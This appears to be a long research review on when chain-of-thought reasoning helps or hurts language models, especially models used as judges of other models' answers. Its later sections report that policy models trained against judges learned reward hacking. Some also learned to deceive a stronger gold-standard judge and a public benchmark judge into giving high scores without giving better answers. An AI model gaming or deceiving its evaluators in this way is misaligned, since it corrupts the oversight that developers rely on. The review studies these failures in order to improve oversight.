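In *To CoT or not to CoT?*, Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) searched 4,642 papers from three conferences and found 110 with a total of 1,218 comparisons between chain of thought and direct answers. Chain of thought raised scores by an average of 14.2 points on symbolic tasks such as sorting words, 12.3 on math and 6.9 on logic. On all other tasks, the average score was 56.8 with chain of thought and 56.1 without.

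Sprague and colleagues ran 14 models on 20 datasets and found the same pattern. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, as much as 95% of the total gain from chain of thought came from questions where an equals sign appeared in the question or the model's response. Chain of thought helped mainly with carrying out calculations, and less with deciding what to calculate. Models did better still when they wrote the problem in formal terms and passed it to a separate solver.

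Even the small gain outside math and logic may overstate the benefit of chain of thought, because it uses more computation than answering directly. Sprague and colleagues point out that a fair comparison would use the same amount of computation for direct answers, for example by combining answers to several prompts. There were a few exceptions to the pattern of small gains. On judging tasks, chain of thought produced large gains on one proprietary dataset for evaluating dialogue, but none in studies of essay scoring.

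An average gain near zero could mean that reasoning makes no difference, or that it helps on some tasks and hurts on others. Liu and colleagues looked for tasks where it hurts.

### Letter strings, faces and vehicles

They took six kinds of task on which psychologists had found that verbal thinking harms people, and adapted one study of each for models. The models all date from 2024, and current ones are far more capable, so these results are a record of what those models did. On three of the tasks, reasoning did clear harm:

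| Model | Artificial grammar: accuracy without and with reasoning | Face recognition: accuracy without and with reasoning | Vehicles: rounds needed without and with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.5%, 64.4% | 64.0%, 51.2% | 2.9, 12.5 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 70.7%, 62.7% | 44.0%, 29.6% | 2.4, 5.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 65.9%, 67.7% | 97.8%, 94.8% | 2.3, 6.4 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 68.0%, 62.0% | 66.0%, 54.6% | Not tested |

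In the artificial grammar task, a model saw 15 strings of letters that followed hidden rules and had to say whether a new string followed them too. Liu and colleagues used 100 sets of rules and 4,400 test strings. Half the test strings broke the rules by a single changed letter, so guessing would score 50%. With chain of thought, GPT-4o's accuracy fell the most, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rose slightly, which could easily be chance.

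One of GPT-4o's mistakes shows how a written step can determine the answer. The model wrote that all the examples were seven letters long, though several were shorter, including DGBDC. This false rule excluded the six-letter string DGBDQC, which GPT-4o then rejected even though it was valid.

Two remedies did little. When GPT-4o wrote five lines of reasoning and voted on the best one, its accuracy rose by about two points. Telling it to look at pairs of letters, a good strategy for these strings, raised accuracy only to 68%. OpenAI's o1-preview, which always reasons before it answers, scored 57.7% on a sample where GPT-4o scored 94.0% without reasoning. The models differ, though, so reasoning may not explain the whole gap.

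In the face recognition task, models saw a photograph of a person and had to find the same person among five other photographs. All the faces in a problem fitted the same description of age, race, gender, eyes and hair, so that description couldn't identify the right one. All six vision models did worse with reasoning, although one drop was small enough to be due to chance and two weak models scored below the 20% expected from guessing.

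The models did worse with chain of thought even though the photograph stayed in their input the whole time. Keeping an output on the screen may therefore not be enough to protect an overseer's judgment.

It isn't clear that the limits of language caused the drop. Liu and colleagues also tried 100 problems in which the faces had different descriptions, so words should have been enough to tell them apart. GPT-4o's accuracy fell even further with chain of thought, from 61% to 32%. When it only had to say whether two photographs showed the same person, its accuracy still fell, from 72% to 62%, so losing track of the order of the pictures can't be the whole explanation. GPT-4o may have reasoned badly about pictures of any kind.

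The vehicle task tests what happens when a rule has exceptions. Each list has ten vehicles in two classes. A descriptor such as "drives on glaciers" or "drives in jungles" points to the right class for about eight of them. Each vehicle also has its own license plate, so a model can get all ten right by remembering which plate goes with which class. The model guesses each vehicle's class, learns whether it was right, and goes through the list again, up to 15 times. All the earlier answers stay in its input.

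On the first pass, GPT-4o did better with reasoning, since a general rule helps with vehicles it hasn't seen. Without reasoning, it typically got the whole list right by the second or third pass, while with reasoning its accuracy leveled off at about 80%, the share of vehicles that follow the rule.

Better instructions removed this problem. When Liu and colleagues told GPT-4o to focus on the license plate, it learned the full list in only 11 of 30 trials. When they told it to check whether an earlier vehicle had the same plate, it succeeded in 14 of 15. With both instructions, it got every vehicle right on the second pass in all 15 trials, just as it did without reasoning. So GPT-4o could reason and still do the task, but by default it reasoned about the wrong feature. A developer can correct this only if they know the right strategy in advance, and for letter strings even good advice recovered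 little of the loss.

### Three tasks with mixed results

In another task, models had to spot a logical inconsistency, such as "if A, then always B" alongside "A, but not B". People get worse at this if they first explain how both statements could be true. On one set of statements, reasoning raised GPT-4o's score from 53% to 94% but lowered Gemini 1.5 Pro's from 73% to 68%. Liu and colleagues think reasoning often helped because models have seen a lot of formal logic in training, whereas the people in the original study had no expertise in it.

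Models also had to judge how full one glass should be for its water to reach the rim at the same tilt as the water in another. People do better at this when they imagine tilting the glasses than when they think in words. Reasoning did not significantly change the accuracy of any of the five models. Liu and colleagues suggest this is because models have no motor imagery for words to displace. Without reasoning, the models got between 35% and 42% right, compared with 25% for guessing, so they also had little skill to lose.

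The last task was to pick the best of four apartments, each with 80 statements about it. Reasoning mostly helped. When one apartment was clearly the best, it raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy from 81% to 95%. Llama 3.1 70B did much worse with reasoning, but this was because it often gave no answer. Liu and colleagues' explanation is that people forget the statements, while a model can go back to all of them and add up the pros and cons.

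But the apartment task comes from Dijksterhuis, whose claim that distraction beats deliberation has held up poorly. If deliberating doesn't harm people on this task, we have no reason to expect it to harm models, and we don't need their better memory to explain why it doesn't.

### How far the parallel with people goes

Liu and colleagues checked whether using psychology to choose tasks had led them to cases where chain of thought was unusually harmful. They compared their 50 results, counting each model and version of a task separately, with 378 comparisons from Sprague and colleagues. They drew 50 of those comparisons at random, 100,000 times. No draw had as large an average drop in performance as their own results, and only 11 draws had at least as many drops.

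The test is weaker evidence than it seems because it treats the 50 results as independent, though they come from only six tasks and 15 come from the logic task. Llama's failures to answer also account for some of the largest drops. The test supports using psychology to decide where to look for harm, but it doesn't show that chain of thought will usually harm models on tasks where deliberation harms people. Chain of thought clearly did harm on only three of the six tasks.

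The pull toward simple rules is the best evidence that people and models share a weakness. GPT-4o's accuracy stalled at almost exactly the level the rule would give, and recovered when it was instructed to use the plates. The evidence about faces is weaker, because describing the robber did the most harm after a delay, and the models were tested without one. A similar drop in accuracy may have a different cause, and Liu and colleagues don't claim that people and models work the same way.

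A broader test suggests that models can use patterns they can't state correctly. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *The Curse of CoT*, gave 16 models a few input-output examples and asked for the output for a new input. Across nine datasets, direct answers beat chain of thought by an average of 5.1 points. A person could put all of the patterns into words, so the limits of language can't explain the lower scores with chain of thought.

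To find out what caused the harm, Zheng and colleagues had models recite Shakespeare's sonnets or count down from a number before answering. Accuracy generally fell as this filler got longer, so part of the harm seems to come from putting text between the examples and the answer. Filler helped Claude Opus 4.5 with math, but those problems didn't require it to learn a pattern from examples. On two datasets, however, models did better after reciting than after reasoning, so the content of the reasoning must have done harm too.

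Models were especially bad at working out the rule. On one dataset, they could state and apply the rule in only 5.3% of cases, yet they answered 16.7% correctly with chain of thought. When they got the right answer, they had evidently often written down the wrong rule.

*Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) starts from Liu and colleagues' results on letter strings. Learned associations help a model recognize a valid string, but unstated associations between social groups and traits can bias its judgments. If reasoning weakens both, it could make a model worse at judging stories but fairer when judging job applications.

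The effect of reasoning also depends on what it focuses on. In *Step-by-step analogical reasoning in humans and neural networks*, Russin, Kim and colleagues (2025) gave 26 people pairs of word analogies that they could read in two ways. People could color the words to bring out one reading at a time. Those who spent longer on the correct reading did better, and misleading similarities between words seemed to harm performance more among those who spent longer on the wrong one. In preliminary tests, language models did worse when they wrote out each possible reading before answering.

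### Longer reasoning in newer models

In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) tested models trained to reason at length. They asked questions such as how many fruits someone has if they have an apple and an orange, with irrelevant statistics in between. Claude Opus 4 answered nearly all of them correctly without reasoning, but only 85% to 90% when it reasoned longest. Accuracy was more stable for OpenAI's o3.

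On questions with five distractions, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from 70% on its shortest answers to 30% on its longest. This comparison sorts five answers to each question by length, so the extra length may be a result of trouble R1 was already having rather than the cause of its errors.

Another of their tasks, which resembles the jam study, asked models to predict students' grades from their habits. Study hours were the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.73. The longer Claude Opus 4 reasoned, the less weight it gave to study hours and the more it gave to sleep and stress, which sound relevant but predicted grades less well. Showing it 16 students with their actual grades largely corrected this.

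On the grades task, two other models also got worse with longer reasoning, one improved, and several showed no clear trend. On standard arithmetic tests, accuracy stayed high however long the models reasoned.

Jin and colleagues had models infer the rules of games from a few examples of play. Most models identified more than 90% of the ordinary rules. On one unusual chess rule, non-reasoning models such as GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 scored 55% to 65%, while reasoning models scored below 25%. But these scores come from different models, and two of the reasoning models had about 32 billion parameters, far fewer than DeepSeek-V3.

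Switching reasoning on and off in the same model, which many recent models allow, is more informative. Reasoning helps in some of these tests and hurts in others. In *SyntaxBench* (2026), which tests operations on individual letters, Qwen3.6-27B was given four examples and scored 95% without reasoning and 89% with it. Gemma4-31B did about equally well either way. *Do LLMs Really Need 10+ Thoughts* (2025) finds almost no benefit from reasoning when models only have to recall facts. On simple reasoning tasks, it finds that models with fewer than about 4 to 8 billion parameters benefit most.

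Results on images are just as uneven. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) reports that reasoning raised the accuracy of 12 models by about 14 points on counting colors and lowered it by about 9 points on a task about volume. Across all tasks, the average gain was 0.9 points. In *VisRes Bench* (2025), reasoning helped every model at every level of difficulty. In *Do Vision-Language Models Measure Up?* (2025), reasoning helped little with reading measuring instruments, where the hard part is seeing exactly where the needle points.

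*More Thought, Less Accuracy?* (2025) offers one explanation for the losses on images. It describes interrupting models partway through their reasoning and making them answer at once. On two tests, accuracy peaked and then fell by more than two points as the reasoning got longer, apparently because the models' perception of the image got worse. This would be closer to verbal overshadowing than anything in Liu and colleagues' face task, because the loss grew with the length of the text.

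*You Only Think Once* (2026) traces the losses in small models to reasoning that never ends. The models kept rechecking ambiguous details in a diagram without seeing them any better. When they did reach an answer, they were right more often than when they answered directly. This may be partly because models probably finish more often on easy questions.

More reasoning can also worsen judgments about people. In *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026), o3 and o4-mini did worse at working out what others believe when they used more reasoning effort, though moderate reasoning helped. DeepSeek-R1 did much better without multiple-choice options, apparently because it had been matching its reasoning to the options instead of working out the answer. A model that judges between two answers is always given options too, so it could make the same mistake.

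In other cases, reasoning leaves an error unchanged. In *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026), four models judging sources responded to whether a source sounded methodical, but treated specious numbers much like plausible ones, with or without reasoning. An overseer with the same weakness could write a careful justification and still miss the specious numbers.

These studies changed the tasks as well as the models, so we can't tell from them whether a current model would still lose 23 points on artificial grammars. They do show that the problem persisted after the models of 2024. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a common pattern in which accuracy first rises and then falls as reasoning gets longer, as Jin and colleagues' theory predicts. The length at which accuracy peaks depends on the task and the model, so a developer would have to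 measure it.

### Whether models told not to reason really stop

All these comparisons need a condition in which the model doesn't reason. Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Inertia*, tested whether six models, including GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, stop reasoning when someone switches it off. A model can still reason in the ordinary text of its answer, so they had GPT-5.5 check whether that text contained a deduction, a calculation or another step toward the answer. Human annotators agreed with GPT-5.5 in 98.8% of cases. These are the shares of responses that contained such a step:

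| Type of question | Reasoning switched off | Also told to answer without any reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 5.2% | 0.1% |
| Multiple choice | 45.6% | 5.4% |
| Open-ended | 99.7% | 62.0% |

The open-ended questions were math problems, which need more working than most yes-or-no questions. But the form of the question also matters in itself, since checking a proposed answer takes less writing than producing one. Lei and colleagues put the same numerical questions to one model, Qwen3-32B, in all three forms with reasoning switched off. The model wrote out a step in 37% of its responses to the yes-or-no version, 87% for multiple choice and 90% for the open-ended version.

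Telling models to give only the answer lowered accuracy on open-ended questions by about 15 points. Lei and colleagues also started the responses of four of the models with "The answer is" for the models to complete, and accuracy fell from 84% to 75% on yes-or-no questions and from 84% to 33% on open-ended ones.

If a model reasons in both conditions, the comparison will understate how much reasoning helps or hurts. This matters most for results that show no difference. Gemma4-31B may have scored the same in both SyntaxBench conditions because reasoning had no effect, or because it was working through the letters each time.

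Liu and colleagues' main comparisons carry much less risk that models reasoned when asked to answer directly. They limited direct answers to ten tokens, which leaves almost no room for reasoning, and allowed 1,000 tokens with chain of thought. The artificial grammar task also asked for a yes or no, the format in which models most often stop after answering. Sprague and colleagues checked that direct answers came early in the output.

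A developer who wants a model to judge without reasoning can use the same safeguards: ask for a yes, a no or a single letter, cap the length, and read a sample of the responses. Lei and colleagues make no claim about what a model computes without writing it down. Claude Opus 4.5's gain from meaningless filler suggests that such unwritten computation can be substantial, so even a ten-token limit removes only the written reasoning.

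## Language models that reason before judging

Tests on letter strings, faces and games provide only indirect evidence of whether reasoning helps models judge AI outputs better. Several teams have tested this more directly by having the same model judge the same answers with and without reasoning.

### One judge in two modes

Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, tested three small Qwen3 models, with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. The models picked the better of two answers to each prompt in RewardBench and saw every pair in both orders. Averaged over the benchmark's four categories, reasoning raised accuracy by about 10 percentage points at every size, from 79% to 90% for the largest model.

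An average gain of that size could still hide many verdicts that reasoning made worse. To find out, Jayarao and colleagues counted how often each mode was right when the other was wrong. These are the shares of verdicts for the largest model:

| Type of prompt | Both modes right | Only right with reasoning | Only right without reasoning | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday chat | 93.4% | 2.7% | 1.8% | 2.1% |
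| Difficult chat | 56.3% | 22.5% | 4.0% | 17.3% |
| Safety | 81.5% | 6.2% | 2.7% | 9.6% |
| Math and code | 79.9% | 16.6% | 1.7% | 1.9% |

On math and code, reasoning corrected almost ten verdicts for every one it made wrong. On everyday chat, the two modes were nearly equally accurate. Some of the verdicts in the fourth column are probably due to chance, because a model's verdict can vary between runs in the same mode.

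The extra computation that Sprague and colleagues warned about doesn't seem to explain these results. Reasoning took about 1.8 times as much computation as judging without it. Combining several verdicts made without reasoning took three times as much and raised average accuracy by less than a point. Showing the judge seven worked examples took about eight times as much and raised it by 4.5 points.

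Safety was the exception. A rubric that spelled out what counts as a proper refusal raised the largest model's accuracy on safety prompts from 84% to 95%, while reasoning raised it only to 88%. Whether an AI should refuse a request depends on a policy, and a judge that doesn't know the policy can't work it out by reasoning longer. The rubric made the smallest model slightly worse, but that model was already no better than chance, scoring below 50% on safety with or without reasoning.

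The benefit extended to other languages. Across 23 language versions of the benchmark, the largest model's accuracy rose in every language, and its average rose from 76% to 84%. Accuracy on everyday chat again did not improve on average, and in simplified Chinese it fell from 96% to 85%, though these tests used only a fifth of the prompts.

### Checking an answer and overthinking it

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Is Not Free*, ran a similar comparison on RewardBench and two harder benchmarks. Reasoning raised the overall accuracy of Qwen3 models from 70% to 78% at 1.7 billion parameters, from 82% to 86.5% at 4 billion, and from 82% to 88% at 8 billion. Accuracy rose most in math and coding. In safety and knowledge, it rose only a little and sometimes fell. Sprague and colleagues had found much the same pattern when models answer questions instead of judging answers.

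Zhang and colleagues also read the judges' explanations to see what reasoning had changed, and they describe three typical cases.

Reasoning sometimes makes the judge check the answer. One problem depended on how many times 7 divides the product of all the whole numbers from 1 to 50. Seven of those numbers are multiples of 7, and 49 counts twice because it is 7 × 7, so the count is 8. Without reasoning, the judge preferred a response that had miscounted 49, because its explanation was more detailed. With reasoning, the judge did the calculation and chose the correct response.

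Often the judge has nothing to check. For example, when one response attributed the color of Mars to iron oxide and the other to copper oxide, the judge chose correctly whether or not it reasoned first.

Reasoning can also bring in considerations that don't matter. On a multiple-choice medical question about testing a patient's sense of vibration, the reasoning judge faulted the better response for not fully explaining why a 128 Hz tuning fork is better than a 256 Hz one. It then chose the worse response, although it had chosen correctly without reasoning.

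The medical case resembles the jam study in that reasoning displaced a correct first impression, though that impression may have been correct only by luck. Without reasoning, the judge preferred the better response partly because it was more detailed, the same cue that misled it about the multiples of 7.

Even with reasoning switched off, Zhang and colleagues' prompt asked the judge for a short explanation before the verdict, so they were comparing a little reasoning with a lot. A judge that gave its verdict without first explaining it might do better or worse than either.

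Reasoning also used about 6 times as many tokens in the two larger models and 19 times as many in the smallest. Jayarao and colleagues reported a much lower figure because they included the computation needed to read the prompt and both answers, which a judge has to do whether or not it reasons.

### Summaries and translations

Unlike a calculation, which a judge can check, a summary or translation is usually evaluated by what people think of it. *DeepSeek-R1 vs. o3-mini* (Larionov, Takeshita and colleagues, 2025) measured how well models' scores for summaries and translations matched human ratings. It compared reasoning models with closely related models that don't reason, such as DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3. OpenAI hasn't said which non-reasoning model is closest to o3-mini, so the researchers assumed it was GPT-4o-mini.

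The table gives correlations with human ratings, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. Relevance means a summary picks out what matters in the article, and consistency means it gets the article's facts right.

| Models, without and with reasoning | Relevance of summaries | Consistency of summaries | Fluency of summaries | English–German translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 | 0.45, 0.30 | 0.33, 0.57 | 0.36, 0.16 | 0.49, 0.36 |
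| Llama 70B, R1 version | 0.44, 0.32 | 0.29, 0.23 | 0.28, 0.33 | 0.59, 0.42 |
| Qwen 32B, R1 version | 0.40, 0.30 | 0.45, 0.54 | 0.35, 0.28 | 0.52, 0.39 |
| Llama 8B, R1 version | 0.36, 0.13 | 0.31, 0.25 | 0.09, 0.15 | 0.48, 0.31 |
| GPT-4o-mini, o3-mini (high effort) | 0.37, 0.31 | 0.43, 0.24 | 0.26, 0.31 | 0.41, 0.58 |

In all five pairs, the reasoning model agreed less with people about relevance than the other model did. People may find it hard to justify their judgments about what matters in an article, so this result fits the worry that giving reasons displaces tacit judgment. The results for fluency and consistency fit it less well. Fluency should be just as hard to put into words, yet agreement about it rose in three pairs. Agreement about consistency, which a judge can check against the article, rose in only two.

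Related models also differ in ways other than whether they reason. For example, Larionov and colleagues suggest that DeepSeek-R1 may have had too little training in other languages, or none in evaluating text. Comparing o3-mini at different levels of reasoning effort is cleaner. More effort raised its correlation with human ratings of English–German translations from 0.47 to 0.58, but made no difference to its scores for summaries.

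The translation prompt required every model to identify errors before scoring, so even the models that don't reason had to state some grounds for their scores.

Long reasoning isn't necessarily a sign of careful judging, either. Most of the reasoning models wrote more when they gave a low score, and o3-mini did so most. This may be because they had to discuss each error they thought they had found.

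### Cues that shouldn't matter

Jayarao and colleagues also tested whether irrelevant changes altered the 4-billion-parameter judge's verdicts. When they swapped the order of the two answers, the verdict stayed the same 83% of the time without reasoning and 91% with it. When they told the judge that 90% of people preferred one of the answers, the figures were 87% and 92%. Padding the worse answer with extra words had the largest effect. The verdict then stayed the same only 74% of the time without reasoning and 83% with it.

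Reasoning may reduce the influence of cues such as answer order by making a judge more accurate, rather than by making it better at ignoring them. A judge that can identify why one answer is wrong has little reason to change its verdict when the order changes, but a judge that is guessing has only such cues to rely on. The results by category support this. On math and code, where reasoning greatly improved accuracy, consistency after a swap rose from 76% to 96%. On everyday chat, where accuracy hardly changed, consistency was 95% with or without reasoning.

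Reasoning made the judge slightly less consistent on both kinds of chat when the prompt named the supposed author of an answer, such as ChatGPT or a human expert.

Reasoning judges still respond to irrelevant cues, so developers may need other remedies. *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) tests three. The first is a prompt that warns the judge about specific biases, such as trusting a claim because an expert made it. The second is a set of five examples of unbiased judging. The third is self-reflection, in which the judge has to find and correct its biases without being warned about any particular one.

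### Judges that favor their own answers

A model often judges its own answers, for instance when a developer uses it both to generate training data and to filter that data. It tends to prefer its own answers to those from other sources, but this may be because its answers are better.

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) separated the two explanations in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* by using math, coding and factual questions with known answers. Eleven models compared their own answers with those of seven others. Stronger models preferred their own answers more often, mostly because those answers were correct. But when a strong model was wrong, it was also more likely than a weak one to prefer its own answer. On competition math, Qwen2.5-72B chose its own answer in 86% of the cases where that answer was wrong and the other was right.

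Chen and colleagues found that judges made this mistake less often when they wrote a long chain of thought first. The researchers suggest that a model needs deeper analysis to overrule its first understanding of a problem than to recognize a correct answer.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, doubt that most of this is self-preference at all. A model that got a question wrong may simply be bad at judging answers to that question, whoever wrote them. To test this, they replaced the judge's own inferior answer with a similarly inferior one from another model. They then calculated

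Δ = P(judge prefers its own inferior answer) − P(judge prefers another model's inferior answer)

where both probabilities come from comparisons with the same better answer. Only the difference counts as self-preference. On a set of general requests, for example, Qwen2.5-7B gave its own inferior answers a 37.6% chance of being better, but it gave other models' inferior answers almost as much, and Δ was only 4.9 points. For the 32-billion-parameter version, the figure fell from 22.3% to 11.9 points. Larger Qwen models therefore made fewer mistakes of this kind, but more of what remained was real self-preference.

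About half of the earlier findings of self-preference were no longer statistically significant after this correction. Roytburg and colleagues also found only limited evidence that a chain of thought reduces the remaining self-preference.

The two results may be compatible, because Roytburg and colleagues asked ordinary models to reason step by step, whereas Chen and colleagues also tested models trained to reason at length. Reasoning could also reduce the mistake without changing self-preference, by helping the judge notice an error it would otherwise have missed in anyone's answer. This distinction hardly matters for an overseer's accuracy, but it matters a great deal for deciding whether a model can be trusted to judge copies of itself.

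### Rewarding a judge for the right verdict

The judges described so far had mostly learned to reason by solving problems. Developers can also train a model to reason specifically about which answer is better. In *J1*, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) did this with reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earns a reward. DeepSeek-GRM, JudgeLRM and RM-R1 are similar judges from the same period.

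The method needs pairs of answers for which the right verdict is known. For 5,000 math problems, Whitehouse and colleagues paired a correct solution with an incorrect one. For 17,000 ordinary user requests, which have no single correct answer, they had a model alter the request and answer the altered version, then used that as the worse answer. If the user asked for a poem about autumn, the worse answer might be about spring.

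The judge then writes its reasoning and a verdict several times for each pair. A correct verdict earns 1 and an incorrect one earns 0. The training algorithm, called GRPO, compares each attempt with the rest of its group:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Here rᵢ is the reward for attempt i. Training makes the text of an attempt more likely if Aᵢ is positive and less likely if it is negative. Suppose the judge makes eight attempts at a pair and six are correct. The mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so Aᵢ is about +0.58 for each correct attempt and about −1.73 for each incorrect one. If all eight are correct, every Aᵢ is zero and the judge learns nothing from that pair.

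A second reward, meant to stop the order of the answers from affecting the verdict, gives the judge 1 only if it picks the better answer in both orders. Before training, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model changed its verdict in 44% of cases when the order was switched, on a benchmark of answers with known correctness. This fell to 37% after training on both orders with the ordinary reward, and to 29% with the second reward. Scoring each answer separately avoided the problem, but the trained judge then gave both answers the same score in 9% of cases.

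Training raised the 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy on RewardBench from 69.5% to 85.7%, and a 70-billion-parameter model's from 85.4% to 93.3%. Without being told to, the trained judges typically listed criteria, wrote their own answer to compare with the two they were judging, and went back to check whether each was correct. A prompt that simply told the judge to think produced richer reasoning than one that told it to plan its evaluation first, but accuracy was about the same.

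Reasoning of this kind may work differently from an explanation that a model writes on request, which is the sort of text that usually accompanies a verdict. *J1* trains the judge to keep only reasoning that tends to lead to the right verdict, however well or badly it reads. By contrast, the judge that Wang and colleagues trained on the Nvidia data learned to imitate the justifications that raters had written, and it was slightly less accurate than the judge that only named the winner.

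Training a model to reason about other problems doesn't fully substitute for training it to judge. On JudgeBench, a set of difficult comparisons, the untrained 70-billion-parameter model picked the right answer in both orders of presentation 48.6% of the time. A version that had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's solutions to other problems scored 46.0%, and the version trained to judge scored 60.0%.

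However, the reward doesn't depend on whether the reasoning is faithful, so the reasoning can help the judge reach a verdict without accurately describing how the judge reached it. Also, on ordinary requests the judge learns to spot answers to a slightly different request, which is only one way an answer can be worse.

This may be why training did less to improve agreement with people. The 70-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 65.7% to 72.9% on answers known to be right or wrong, but only from 65.9% to 66.3% on predicting which answer people had preferred. A 27-billion-parameter reward model that outputs a number without any reasoning predicted those preferences best in the comparison, at 68.3%.

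### Training other models against a judge

All these tests use fixed sets of answers, so a judge can do well on them and still fail once a model is trained to get high ratings from it.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, tested whether reasoning helps a judge under this pressure. This team, from Meta and Yale, is different from the Liu and colleagues who tested models on letter strings and faces.

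To see whether a judge is being exploited, researchers need a separate measure of quality. Liu and colleagues used a stronger model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, as a "gold-standard judge" and treated its scores from 0 to 9 as correct. The experiment had three stages:

1. The gold-standard judge scored responses to a wide range of requests, which gave about 164,000 examples.
2. Smaller Qwen3 models learned from these examples to judge as it did, some as direct judges and some as reasoning judges.
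3. Three other language models, with 4 to 8 billion parameters, learned to write responses that a small judge scored highly. The gold-standard judge then scored their responses to 1,000 new requests.

If a small judge has really learned the standard, its scores and the gold-standard judge's scores should rise together in the last stage.

The direct judges learned only to predict the score. The reasoning judges first learned to imitate the gold-standard judge's written reasoning as well as its scores, and then practiced with reinforcement learning. Where ŝ is the small judge's score and s is the gold-standard judge's, the reward was

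r = (81 − (ŝ − s)²) / 81

or −1 if the judge didn't give a valid score. The 81 is the largest possible squared error, 9². A judge that says 5 when the right score is 7 therefore still earns 77/81, or about 0.95, whereas *J1* gives nothing for a near miss. In practice this second step mainly stopped the judges from producing badly formatted output, which had happened 5% to 10% of the time, so most of their skill seems to have come from the imitation.

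In the last stage, the reward for a response was the average of the judge's possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge gave each one. A response can therefore earn slightly more by making a high score slightly more likely, unless the judge's reasoning has already settled on a single score.

### Similar test scores, different results in training

Direct and reasoning judges agreed with the gold-standard judge about equally well on a fixed set of 738 test examples. Liu and colleagues measured agreement using Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. A direct judge with 14 billion parameters scored 0.88, while reasoning judges with 4 billion and 8 billion scored 0.86 and 0.89. A developer relying on this test would have had no reason to choose the 4-billion reasoning judge over the direct one.

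The difference was large in training. Models trained against direct judges mostly ended up with the top score of 9 from those judges. Their scores from the gold-standard judge rose and then fell sharply, because the models had learned to exploit the direct judges' mistakes (reward hacking). This happened with direct judges of every size, though it took longer with larger ones. A penalty for drifting from the original model didn't prevent it.

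Models trained against the 4- and 8-billion-parameter reasoning judges also got close to the top score from their training judge, but this time the gold-standard judge also gave them high scores. Its scores rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 training steps and then much faster.

The sudden rise came from a second kind of exploitation. Liu and colleagues read the responses and found that the models had learned to deceive the gold-standard judge into giving high scores without giving users better answers. One model did this consistently across the 100 examples they inspected. They had already written the judge's instructions to guard against manipulation, and the deception still worked after they rewrote the instructions to target it.

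It also worked on a judge that had played no part in the training. Arena-Hard-V2 is a public benchmark on which OpenAI's GPT-4.1 compares a model's responses with those of a standard competitor. A small Llama model trained against the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge won about 90% of its comparisons in creative writing, more than Google's much more capable Gemini 2.5, but only 39% on the benchmark's hard prompts. Another version, trained against a reasoning judge that compares pairs of responses, won 91% in creative writing and 86% on hard prompts, which put it almost level with OpenAI's o3.

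These judges date from 2025, and current ones may be harder to fool. But gpt-oss-120b was fooled even though it wrote out its reasoning and ran at its highest reasoning effort.

### What the reasoning judges had learned

Liu and colleagues then changed one thing at a time to find out why the reasoning judges had led to such high scores from the gold-standard judge:

| Small judge | Agreement on the fixed test | Gold-standard judge's scores late in training |
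|---|---|---|
| Direct, 14 billion parameters | 0.88 | Low |
| Direct, 14 billion, with rubrics | 0.90 | Low |
| Reasoning, 4 billion | 0.86 | High |
| Reasoning, 8 billion | 0.89 | High |
| Reasoning, 4 billion, never saw the gold-standard judge's reasoning | 0.85 | Low |
| Reasoning, 8 billion, never saw the gold-standard judge's reasoning | 0.86 | Low |
| Reasoning, 8 billion, medium effort (about 200 tokens) | 0.86 | Mixed |
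| Reasoning, 8 billion, low effort (about 43 tokens) | 0.80 | Mostly low |

The gold-standard judge wrote a separate rubric for each request. With these rubrics, the direct judge had the highest agreement in the table, but models still exploited it. Judges that learned to reason through reinforcement learning alone, without seeing the gold-standard judge's reasoning, did no better than direct judges. The length of the reasoning also mattered, since the two successful judges had learned from high-effort reasoning, which averaged almost 1,000 tokens in the 8-billion-parameter judge.

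The judge's size seems to matter too. Models also exploited a reasoning judge with only 1.7 billion parameters, although the gold-standard judge's scores fell less than they did with a direct judge of the same size.

Reasoning before the verdict was therefore not enough. The judges that led to high scores had also learned in detail how the gold-standard judge reasons. A rubric lists the criteria a judge should use but doesn't explain how to apply them to a particular response.

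This suggests an explanation for the deception. The small judges may have imitated the gold-standard judge so closely that they picked up its weaknesses as well as its standards, so responses that fooled them also fooled it. Other judges would be less likely to share a direct judge's mistakes, so they wouldn't give high scores to responses that exploited them. Liu and colleagues don't test this explanation, but it would account for why the gold-standard judge's reasoning made so much difference.

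If that is right, the experiment shows that reasoning judges passed on the gold-standard judge's preferences more accurately, including ones that judge shouldn't have had. It doesn't show that reasoning judges are harder to exploit. The slow rise in scores before deception became dominant may have been real improvement, but we can't tell because no people rated the responses.

The reasoning judges' failure could be more dangerous for a developer than the direct judges' failure. A developer who trains a model against a direct judge and checks its progress with a stronger judge will see the stronger judge's scores fall, and can stop. With the reasoning judges, those scores kept rising, and the researchers discovered the problem by reading the responses. They recommend using several judges and training them on deceptive responses. Using several judges may not be enough, since a model that had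 never trained against GPT-4.1 still fooled it.

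## What giving reasons does to confidence

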